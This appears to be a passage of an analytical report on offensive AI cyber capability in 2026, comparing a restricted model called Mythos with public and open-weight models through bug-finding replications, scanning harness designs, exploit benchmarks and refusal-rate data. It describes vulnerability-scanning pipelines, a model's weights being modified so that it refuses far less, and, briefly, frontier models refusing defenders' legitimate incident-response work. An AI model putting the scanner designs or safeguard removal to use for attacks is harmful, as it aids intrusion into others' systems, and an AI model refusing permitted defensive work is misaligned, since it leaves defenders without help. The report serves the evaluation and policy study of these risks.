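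Fort acknowledges that the experiments do not show open models can find this flaw and build a working exploit on their own, and calls the scores an upper bound on what the same models would manage in a fully autonomous scan. When Fort asked how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, the models discussed it fluently, but none had to build anything that ran. Fort suspects that Mythos's real lead is in inventing ways around the obstacles in a difficult exploit. Fort mainly concludes that the value lies in the system around the model, not in the model itself. AISLE makes the same claim in its sales pitch, though later tests by other people give it some support.

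### How much the right function gives away

Critics replied that Fort had done the hardest part for the models. Mythos Preview found the FreeBSD flaw after several hours of scanning hundreds of files, while the models Fort tested started with the function that contained it.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tests this objection. Semgrep staff asked five models to find the vulnerability, without Fort's hints, and ran each test eight times. No model fully explained the flaw when given the whole OpenBSD file, and Claude Opus 4.6 missed it in all eight runs. Given only the right function, Opus 4.6 fully explained the flaw once and got two of its three parts in the other seven runs. On the FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 listed the right function first in two of eight runs. Opus 4.6 named it in seven, but only after reporting something else.

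Semgrep concluded that none of the models it tested finds these flaws without extremely revealing hints. But in its own tests, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 described part of the FreeBSD flaw's mechanism in all eight runs when given only the function and no hint, though neither got full marks. For that flaw, isolating the function seems to have helped much more than any hint about what to look for.

A University College London study, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026), has the tightest controls. David and Gervais chose six flaws that public records link to Mythos and gave three models the file containing each flaw. All three had the same prompt, read-only tools, and limits on time and tokens. With three attempts per flaw, GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, Claude in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. No model found the OpenBSD flaw. The models seldom reported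 nothing. They usually settled early on something else in the file that looked like a bug, and Kimi K2 proposed the most candidates.

Some of those low scores may come from old models. David and Gervais label the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the technical names they list for the Claude and Kimi models point to releases from May and July 2025. They acknowledge that they did not test the models on clean code. They also did not test Mythos, so nobody knows whether it would have scored 6 or 18 out of 18 with three short attempts per flaw, whereas Anthropic's successes came from much longer searches.

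A better harness can make up for some of this. The security company Vidoc, which also sells a product in this field, ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in a free, open-source harness. The model first read a file and planned how to divide it into chunks, and then a separate copy of the model examined each chunk, so no person told the model which function to examine. In Vidoc's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs. The same model missed it in all eight runs when Semgrep gave it the whole file at once. The two companies scored answers differently, but the chunking must account for much of such a large improvement.

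The choice of model also mattered, as GPT-5.4 failed on the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs in Vidoc's harness. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in Botan, an encryption library, in every run. Neither fully worked out the flaws in the video tool FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. Vidoc still chose which files the models examined. It split the FreeBSD file into 42 chunks and didn't report how many false alarms came from the 41 without the flaw.

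### Searching without being told where to look

In *System Over Model*, Fort answers the critics with a scanner that goes through every file in a project separately. It has a cheap model write a short briefing on the file, sends a second request to find flaws, and then runs several rounds of sceptical review meant to filter out mistakes. During review, the model can search the rest of the project for related code. The prompts include worked examples of memory errors, so the model gets a general hint about the kind of flaw to expect but not about its location.

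Three models were in both this test and Fort's earlier test with the isolated function. The figures are correct answers out of three runs.

| Model | Flawed function, one question | Repaired function, one question | Flawed file, scanner | Repaired file, scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The smallest model improved the most. When asked a single question, it had flagged the repaired function every time, but with the scanner it no longer flagged it. However, two of the models missed the real flaw more often with the scanner. Fort counted a run on the repaired file as correct if it produced no alert about this flaw, so the table doesn't include other false alarms in the file.

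Fort then ran the scanner on the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores by hand, with help from coding assistants. Several were real, including a memory error about 26 years old. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed another bug and committed to fixing it. The whole weekend's work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100 in API fees.

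A cheap public model can find new bugs in a large, well-kept codebase without being told where to look. That answers the strongest version of the objection, but it doesn't show that the scanner matches Mythos. Fort doesn't report that the scanner rediscovered the harder OpenBSD flaw, and says it would probably miss most of the flaws AISLE had earlier found in the encryption library OpenSSL. People also had to pick out the real bugs from the scanner's results.

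clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* gives a good idea of that pile. The author, who teaches a paid course on such methods, ran AISLE's scanner on the roughly 50 files around the FreeBSD flaw, using two open-weight models small enough for a home graphics card. Google's Gemma 4 31B produced 157 candidates, of which 30 survived review. The known flaw was not among them, because Gemma had described a length check that the code does not contain. The author read all 30 and found one real defect, a different one. GPT-OSS-20b left 21 findings, and its reviewers had voted the known flaw into a pile of 47 uncertain ones.

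Repeating the runs mostly eliminated the misses. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further scans of the file, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived review in 11 of 14 tries. Stopping after one run would have led to the wrong conclusion about both models. The false alarms remained, so the author added a stage in which the same model had to trace each finding back to a point that an attacker could reach. This cut Gemma's 30 findings to 5. When the author fed in the known flaw separately, the new stage kept it all five times. The rerun confirms that small models can find the flaw, but it also shows that someone who knows the field has to build the filters and read the remaining findings.

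Niels Provos went further with IronCurtain, a free harness described in a guest post for APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry. One copy of the model keeps a journal and selects what to investigate next, while other copies read code, identify possible flaws and write small test programs to check them. Provos began with the OpenBSD flaw and had an unusual advantage because he had added the faulty code himself in 1998. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw by reading the code, and Opus 4.6 then reproduced the crash with Provos guiding it manually. This replication is weak evidence that the models can find such flaws unaided.

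IronCurtain's later finds are better evidence. Provos reports previously unknown flaws or significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. In one of them, the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.1 ran the search from start to finish. It isolated an 18-year-old flaw in how a library reserves memory, then produced a test that confirmed it. Because the flaw was unknown, nobody could have given the model hints about it. A run costs between $30 and $150.

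Of the three answers to the critics, Provos's test comes closest to what Anthropic described, since it combines search, testing and a proof of concept in one process with an open-weight model. But Provos withheld the names of the projects until their maintainers could fix the flaws, so outsiders could not check the results. Building the harness also took a veteran security engineer. A smaller model that Provos tried could not run it, and Provos switched to the stronger Opus 4.7 to judge how serious the flaw GLM found was.

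Other finds support the same conclusion. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes a harness that used the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro to find a wolfSSL flaw first reported by Mythos, in 2.25 hours for $1.39. FreeBSD credited AISLE with three new flaws in April 2026, while Anthropic had two that month and one in March. Fort calls this a draw in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*. The AISLE flaws are real, but Fort doesn't say which models the company's system used, and the number of advisories depends heavily on how long each team searched. Fort also doesn't claim that AISLE matched Mythos at building exploits.

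### What false alarms do to a search

When flaws are rare, even an error rate that sounds modest can make a scanner nearly useless. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of which contain a real flaw. A scanner that catches all 10 but also wrongly flags half of the sound functions produces 4,995 false alarms.

- Real flaws flagged: 10
- Sound functions wrongly flagged: half of 9,990, or 4,995
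- Total alerts: 5,005
- Share of alerts that are real: 10 ÷ 5,005, or about 0.2%

If a specialist needs half an hour to check each alert, checking the whole list takes about 2,500 hours, more than a working year. An attacker who needs only one flaw would still have to check about 455 alerts on average before finding a real one.

An error rate of one half is plausible. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, a 2026 paper that argues for specialised security models, found that general models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of sound functions. The paper's specialised model had the lowest rate, at 9.7%. In the invented program, even that rate would produce about 969 false alarms, and only 1% of alerts would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one sound function in 1,000.

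Running the program is the best way to check a suspected flaw. When Carlini and colleagues searched FFmpeg, they used a tool that detects memory errors as the program runs, and it had produced no false alarms by the time they wrote. A model that can write an input that crashes the program therefore saves its user most of the checking. This doesn't work for flaws that cause no crash, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in, and Carlini and colleagues say they lose their near-perfect check in such cases.

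Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that nobody outside Anthropic knows how many false alarms Mythos raises before filtering. Critics are right that small models raise far too many false alarms, but they can't say whether Mythos is much better. In Semgrep's benchmark, one open-weight model had higher precision (the share of alerts that are real) than Mythos, but the result covers only one type of flaw and is also unreliable because the scoring was unequal.

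### Which stages are common and which are not

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) is the newest and largest comparison. It tested 24 combinations of model and harness, twice each, on a real program whose flaws were not yet public, which reduces the chance that a model was remembering the answers. Together the models found 265 security flaws that survived review. The best model, GLM-5.3, found 160 over its two runs, and 38 flaws were each found by only one model. Qwen 3.8, with just 27 billion parameters, averaged 96 flaws per run, more than GPT-5.5 with 86.5. The harnesses differed between models, so differences in these figures may not come from the models alone.

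Depending on the model, 5.5% to 34.5% of security reports were wrong or unconfirmed after the model had reviewed its own findings. That is far better than 99.8%, partly because this program had hundreds of flaws in about 150 files. The same models would do worse on code that experts have been fixing for decades.

Galea Curmi and Wilde also measured how much a more detailed prompt helps different models. They gave four models a bare prompt, then a detailed one with a map of how the program's functions connect. The small Gemma model went from 13 flaws to 25.5, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 80. If this holds generally, a test that supplies plenty of context, as Fort's first study did, will make weak and strong models look more alike than they would without that help.

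The tests show that many models, including small open-weight ones, can now recognise a simple flaw in a function that someone has picked out. For subtle flaws, success depends on the model, the harness and some luck. If Anthropic's test is sound, many models can probably also write a demonstration for an easy flaw. Public models can also search large codebases and find new flaws when a skilled person builds the harness and checks the results.

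This evidence doesn't show that public models find the hardest flaws as often as Mythos does, or with as little labour. No independent test reported here gave Mythos and the public models the same search under the same conditions. Galea Curmi and Wilde list only the 265 flaws that their models found, so their study can't show whether Mythos 5 would find 100 more in the same program.

The replications hardly test whether other models can build a working exploit. Fort and Vidoc did not attempt a full one. Carlini and colleagues compared two Claude models at this stage, using flaws in the Firefox browser that Opus 4.6 had found. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times when they repeated the experiment. Anthropic ran that test as well, but the result is evidence against the company's later argument. Anthropic's claim about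 the Amazon report concerns the common stages, and people who cite AISLE's study to show that Mythos is nothing special are applying it to exploit building, which the study did not test.

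## Measuring how far behind the public models are

Testing a public model on one flaw can show that it is capable of a task, but not how often it would succeed on the next hundred flaws or whether it would still be making progress six hours into an attack. Broader tests measure both, and since April 2026 government institutes, universities and AI companies have run them on the Mythos models and public ones.

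### What the broader tests cover

In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to break into a system and read a secret string, the flag. In the print shop example, the flag would be in a private file on the photo server. Success depends only on whether the model gets the string, so nobody has to judge its explanation. AISI has a suite of these tasks at four levels of difficulty. Each task tests a single skill, such as breaking weak encryption, and the model is told that there is something to find.

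Cyber ranges join many steps together. AISI's main range, The Last Ones, is the 32-step corporate attack described earlier, and it starts with the attacker already having network access. Its early versions had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

In exploit benchmarks such as ExploitBench, the model starts with a known flaw and has to write a working exploit. These benchmarks don't test the search for the flaw, the stage that most replications of Mythos's finds focused on.

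A fourth measure, the time horizon, combines results on easy and hard tasks into one number. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the suite can only give a lower bound on that model's time horizon.

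### Whether GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos Preview

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. A few weeks later GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, finished it in 2 of 10. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* also reports that Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks.

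Neither result shows that one model is better than the other. AISI's margins of error on the expert tasks were 8.7 points for Mythos Preview and 8.0 for GPT-5.5. If the two scores are independent, the margin on their difference is √(8.7² + 8.0²), or about 11.8 points. The observed difference is 2.8 points, so the data are consistent with GPT-5.5 being well ahead or somewhat behind. Mythos Preview's score has also changed by more than 2.8 points since AISI first published it as 73%. A task-by-task comparison would be more precise, because both models attempted the same tasks and some of the noise would cancel out.

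The range result is even less informative. One model completed the range in 3 of its ten runs and the other in 2, which is as evenly as five completions can split. This is no evidence that Mythos Preview is better, but it's also poor evidence that the two are equal. With ten runs, 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and 2 successes with one from about 3% to 56%. To have a good chance of telling a model that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 20% of the time, AISI would need roughly 290 runs of each.

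The comparison had a further problem because, as Epoch AI points out, AISI's first tests used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved during development), while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. When AISI tested the later checkpoint, it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 in the same report. It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, and no other model had completed it.

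Even a 6-to-3 split could easily be luck, since equally good models would produce one at least that uneven in about 37% of such trials. But across both ranges, Mythos Preview finished 9 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 20, and equally good models would produce a gap at least that wide only about 7% of the time. That's a hint that the version Anthropic gave its partners was better than GPT-5.5 at long attacks. The earlier results came from a weaker version of Mythos and too few runs, so they didn't support the suggestion The Decoder drew from them, that Anthropic could have skipped its extra caution with the model.

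Larger tests measure the gap more precisely. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives both models' scores with standard errors, which show how much a score would typically vary if the tester repeated the test. A gap usually needs to be about twice its own standard error before chance is unlikely to explain it.

| CAISI test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
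|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 capture-the-flag tasks | 65.6% ± 2.8 | 70.5% ± 2.7 | 4.9 points to GPT-5.5 | 3.9 |
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws in Chrome's engine | 57.2% ± 1.1 | 40.7% ± 1.1 | 16.5 points to Mythos Preview | 1.6 |

In mid-2026, GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview at isolated security puzzles, and the gap between their capture-the-flag scores is too small to show which model is ahead. GPT-5.5 was clearly worse at building browser exploits, where the ExploitBench gap is about ten times its standard error. Whether public models could "do the same" therefore depended on the task.

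### Tests that have become too easy

Some tests make models look alike because all the scores are close to the maximum. CyberGym tests whether a model can crash a program when given a description of a historical flaw in it. In June, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for verified defenders, scored 85.6%. Epoch AI suspects that the benchmark has effectively reached its ceiling, partly because some descriptions are too vague for any model to identify the right flaw. A developer could still quote these three scores to suggest that its restricted model is little better than a public one. The gap is wider on ExploitGym, a harder benchmark, where OpenAI reported 25.95% for GPT-5.5 and 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

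The security company Irregular saw the same pattern when it tested two general models from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older model already did well on short, well-defined tasks, so the gains there were modest, from 94% to 100% on network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws. On attacks with many stages, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. On 226 challenges against real, current software and hardware, with no planted flaws, the number solved rose from 34 to 86. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category.

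The two models scored 51% and 52% on evasion, one of the short tasks. The early AISI ranges don't test evasion. If models are improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at other skills, scores on undefended ranges will overstate how quickly they are getting better at attacking monitored networks.

### Exploit building on a larger scale

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 real flaws from ordinary programs, Chrome's engine and the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It succeeds if it uses that flaw to run its own code on the target and read a secret flag. AI judges check that it used the flaw it was given. In the main test, the researchers switched off standard defences, such as random placement of code in memory, and allowed one attempt of up to two hours per flaw.

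Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120, and GPT-5.4 on 54. None of the other four models succeeded on more than 15, and the open-weight GLM-5.1 succeeded on 4.

Both leading models attempted the same flaws, so they can be compared on the ones where their results differed. Both exploited 91. Of the two, only Mythos Preview exploited another 66, and only GPT-5.5 exploited another 29. Two equally good models would split those 95 flaws about evenly, and chance would produce a split as uneven as 66 to 29 less than once in a thousand trials. Ten runs of a cyber range would be too few for the same test to detect a difference of this size.

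Besides chance, differences in how the models were tested might help explain the gap. Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions that the other models didn't have. Anthropic helped run its tests, and only one AI judge, Anthropic's Claude Code, assessed the results, while most other models had two. When the team checked that judge against human experts on 58 cases, it made two mistakes, both times accepting an exploit that had used the wrong flaw. At that rate, it would have added about five successes to Mythos Preview's total, which isn't enough to close the gap.

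The size of the lead depends a good deal on what counts:

- If any route to the flag counts, including flaws the models found for themselves along the way, Mythos Preview leads by only 226 to 210. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw did the job.
- In the Linux kernel, which Wang and colleagues regard as the hardest target, GPT-5.5 leads by 22 to 12.
- When the team reran the successful cases with standard defences switched on, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21.

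The last comparison, with defences on, is the closest to real conditions. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 shrinks from 37 flaws in the main test to 24, but its successes rise from about 1.3 times GPT-5.5's total to more than twice that total. The headline totals don't show this change or GPT-5.5's lead in the kernel.

### Restricted and general models of one generation

OpenAI sells general models to the public and offers approved customers cyber versions, which have extra training in security work and refuse less often. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored 32.1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the general models Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42.4% and 30.3%. OpenAI tested both general models without their production safeguards, so their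 scores measure latent capability. The public version of Astra refuses to write exploits.

| Model | Access | Wang and colleagues | OpenAI, June 2026 | OpenAI, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Vetted | 17.5% | | |
| GPT-5.5 | General | 13.4% | 25.95% | |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted | | 39.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | | | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | Vetted | | | 32.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | | | 42.4% |
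| GPT-6 Cyber | Vetted | | | 48.5% |

Scores in the table can be safely compared only within a single column. GPT-5.5 has two scores, one almost twice the other, because different people ran the benchmark in different ways. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored higher than GPT-5.6 Cyber, but OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Cyber did better in a direct comparison, and adds that the company had moved to a new implementation of the benchmark. A critic who compares a restricted model's score from one announcement with a public model's score from another may be measuring the change in set-up.

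In the last column, the restricted version of GPT-6 leads the general one by 6.1 points. If OpenAI ran each of the 898 tasks once, that lead is about two and a half times its standard error, so it's probably a real difference. The 1.8-point gap in the GPT-5.6 generation could be chance. The cyber versions aren't better at everything. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.6 Cyber when OpenAI stopped each run after 300 turns, though its lead was smaller when the limit was 600.

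The difference between generations is larger than either of those gaps. Astra, a general model, scores 10.3 points higher than GPT-5.6 Cyber. A claim that GPT-5.6 Cyber could do things no general model could do would have been plausible for only a few weeks or months, at least for latent capability.

Anthropic's line-up is different because Fable and Mythos are the same model, and the ExploitGym scores OpenAI lists for Fable come from Mythos. The relevant comparison is therefore with Anthropic's less capable general model or with other companies' models. OpenAI lists Mythos 5 at 28.4%, Mythos 5.1 at 30.4% and the general Claude Opus 5 at 22.0%. Anthropic agrees that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests it reports. But GPT-5.6 Sol scores 30.3%, about the same as Mythos 5.1, and Astra scores 12 points higher. OpenAI ran its own models without the benchmark's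 six-hour limit, which it says made little difference.

Some of the same models have also been tested on multi-stage attacks, and Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular, which built the benchmark, that results from different companies are comparable. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs in June, against 16.6% for Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public alternative. Mythos 5 was therefore far ahead of Opus 4.8 when the government ordered its withdrawal, but Astra, one of OpenAI's general models, overtook it later that year with 59%.

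High scores on old flaws also call for some caution. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, whose flaws were public before OpenAI tested the model. Because models might have seen some of them in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's engine dating from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on these, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when OpenAI relaxed the limit on turns. Memorisation isn't the only possible reason for Astra's drop, since the new test gives credit only for running code, which some of the flaws may not allow. Astra therefore still leads on flaws it can't have memorised, but its perfect score on ExploitBench is a poor guide to how it would do against future versions of the browser.

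### How far behind the open-weight models are

Open-weight models matter most for the baseline because nobody can withdraw them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measures their lag in months. AISI finds the closed model with the closest score and counts the time between the two releases. By this measure, the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

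The range of 4 to 7 months comes mainly from two kinds of test. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the strongest models even when it came out.

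AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges and many tasks. But only 8 of the 70 tasks are at expert level, so with five attempts at each, a model's expert score depends on just 40 attempts. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices help explain why ten attempts per model is normal, since comparing two models properly would take 290 runs of each, at about $25,000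 per model at Opus prices.

CAISI, using different tests, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, which makes the four-month figure more credible. But this agreement concerns closed models from February, before the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In CAISI's results on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. AISI warns that the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the April jump. The estimate of "four to seven months behind" describes how long open models took to reach a level that closed models had already passed, so it can't be used to predict when an open model will match Mythos Preview.

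### Why the estimates of the lag differ

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at 6 to 7 months. Epoch AI and AISI measured different things, so this figure does not show that the narrowing AISI found in July has reversed.

They tested different models. Epoch's leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks while it worked on safety, so the release date could be either the announcement or the day people could download the model. Counting from the announcement makes the lag about half a month shorter.

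The tests also differ. Epoch combines benchmark scores into one index, which had roughly fifteen benchmarks when Epoch described it in June, most of them measuring exploit building. AISI's narrow tasks cover a wider mix of skills. If open models are weakest at exploit building, as the ExploitGym and ExploitBench results suggest, an index that gives it more weight will show a longer lag. AISI's figure from the ranges, just under seven months, falls within Epoch's estimate, so only its figure of four or five months on narrow tasks conflicts with Epoch's.

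Timing can also make the measured lag grow. Suppose the best closed models improve suddenly in April while open models improve steadily. An open model released in June may match a closed model from February, a lag of four months. If the next open model, released in August, is better but still below the April level, it matches a closed model from February or March. The lag has then grown to five or six months even though open models kept improving. GLM-5.3 fits this pattern when its lag is counted from its release, since its position on Epoch's index corresponds to closed models from January or February.

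Open models seem to lag further behind closed ones in cyber skills than in general ability. In May, Epoch AI found that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January on its general index. Ordinary coding or reasoning scores may therefore make an open model look closer to the restricted models in cyber skills than it is.

A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability. If closed models double the length of task they can handle every eight months, and open models are eight months behind, the open models can handle tasks half as long. If the doubling time then falls to four months and the lag to six, the open models can handle tasks only about 35% as long. AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 in February 2026, so the gap in ability could have stayed the same or grown, even though AISI found that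 the lag in months has narrowed.

### How the token budget changes the answer

All of these results depend on how long the tester let the models work. AISI limits narrow tasks to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what recent models can do. It allows 100 million tokens on the ranges, and the best models were still improving when they reached that limit.

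GLM-5.2's runs on The Last Ones show how much the measured lag can depend on the token budget. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It then kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled and Opus 4.6 continued. A tester whose budget ran out around step 7 would have ranked GLM-5.2 first by a small margin and reported no lag. With enough tokens to reach step 11, the tester would have rated it level with Opus 4.6 and put the lag at four months. With the full 100 million tokens, AISI found it level with Opus 4.5 and put the lag at nearly seven months. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a particular security skill or because it couldn't keep following a long plan.

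ExploitGym shows a similar effect with time. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first 30 minutes, whereas Mythos Preview was still adding successes well past two hours. Mythos Preview's successful runs in the main test took 55 minutes on average. A half-hour limit would have removed many of its successes but very few of Opus 4.6's, so short tests make other models look closer to Mythos Preview than they are.

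Equal token limits may not be the right basis for comparison, because an attacker's budget is in money. The $85 that pays for one run with Opus 4.6 would pay for about 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those extra runs could make up for a low success rate if the cheaper model fails through bad luck, but they won't help if it always gets stuck at the same step. AISI published averages over ten runs at equal token limits, which can't show how the models would compare at equal cost.

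## Separating what a model can do from what users can reach

When CAISI compared Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 at building exploits, it switched off the American companies' system-level safeguards to find out the most each model could do. These safeguards sit outside a model and screen its inputs and outputs. The public gets GPT-5.5 with them on, but someone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets no outside screening. CAISI's scores are therefore close to latent capability, while attackers choose between models by what they can get out of them.

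Suppose three models could each turn the print shop's caption bug into a working exploit. Model A refuses, and it runs only on its developer's servers, so the developer can spot people who keep trying and close their accounts. Model B refuses just as often, but anyone can download it and remove the refusals. Model C writes the exploit for anyone who asks. With safeguards off, all three get the same benchmark score. An attacker would use C, or B with a little more work, so the baseline should include the full capability of those two models but not of A.

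### How much a model refuses

OpenAI reports that its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, finished The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, in 7 of 10 attempts, which measures what Sol can do. To measure what it will do for different users, OpenAI put together a set of requests for advanced security work, such as chaining exploits, bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine, and counted how often each model complied.

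| Model | Who can use it | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anyone | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without system-level safeguards | Vetted defenders | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted specialists | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Vetted specialists | 95.0% |

Removing the outer screening raised Sol's rate by only half a percentage point, or one request in 200. Nearly all of these refusals must therefore come from Sol's own training. GPT-5.6-Cyber is built on Sol, and OpenAI trained it to refuse less, so the jump from 2% to 95% reflects fewer refusals more than greater skill.

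OpenAI wrote the requests itself, and a model can complete a request badly. The 2.0% covers only those requests, so it doesn't mean that Sol refuses 98% of all dangerous work. The version for vetted defenders beat GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench, which consists of building exploits for Chrome, but refused to write a tool for decrypting the browser's stored cookies. A refusal rate depends on the list of requests as well as the model, so rates from different companies' lists can't be compared.

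Refusals also hold back defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them meet high refusal rates across the leading models. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its responders could not use frontier models, according to a security architect quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Because the stronger models refused, the responders used GLM-5.2, a weaker model they could run themselves, for part of the defence.

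### What the substitutes refuse

For premise 1, the safeguards on the public models matter as much as those on Fable 5. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

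CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are more mixed. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But on ten ExploitBench tasks, which have no openly malicious framing, it never refused in up to 300 turns. CAISI's results are consistent with SaferAI's if SaferAI's tasks were more like the exploit tasks than the openly malicious requests. In that case, GLM-5.2's refusals protect against users who state a malicious purpose, which few criminals need to do.

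This can reverse the ranking of two models. On CAISI's ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, so an attacker who got past GPT-5.5's safeguards would have to keep more than about 53% of its score to do better than with GLM-5.2. A jailbreak that garbles the model's answers might not leave that much. The calculation somewhat favors GLM-5.2, because the score includes credit for crashes as well as takeovers, and attackers want takeovers.

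Axios reported in August that Z.ai gave early access to GLM-5.3, the next model in the series, only to selected security partners in controlled environments. Such vetting stops working once the weights are public. Anthropic then tested the downloadable model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, GLM-5.3 built complete Chrome exploits in 50 of 410 runs and Mythos did so in 56 of 410, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As released, GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, but after Anthropic modified the weights, it refused 6% of them.

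Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in making open ones look dangerous. However, CAISI had concluded in late September that GLM-5.3 could automate exploits at a level similar to Mythos, so the capability figure has some independent support. But many criminals lack the computing power needed to run the modified model at a useful speed. Other open-weight models also did worse on a harder internal test, where Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never succeeded, while Mythos succeeded 6% of the time and GLM-5.3 4%. In April, no downloadable model could substitute for Mythos Preview in building exploits, but by the end of September one could, at least for known flaws in Chrome.

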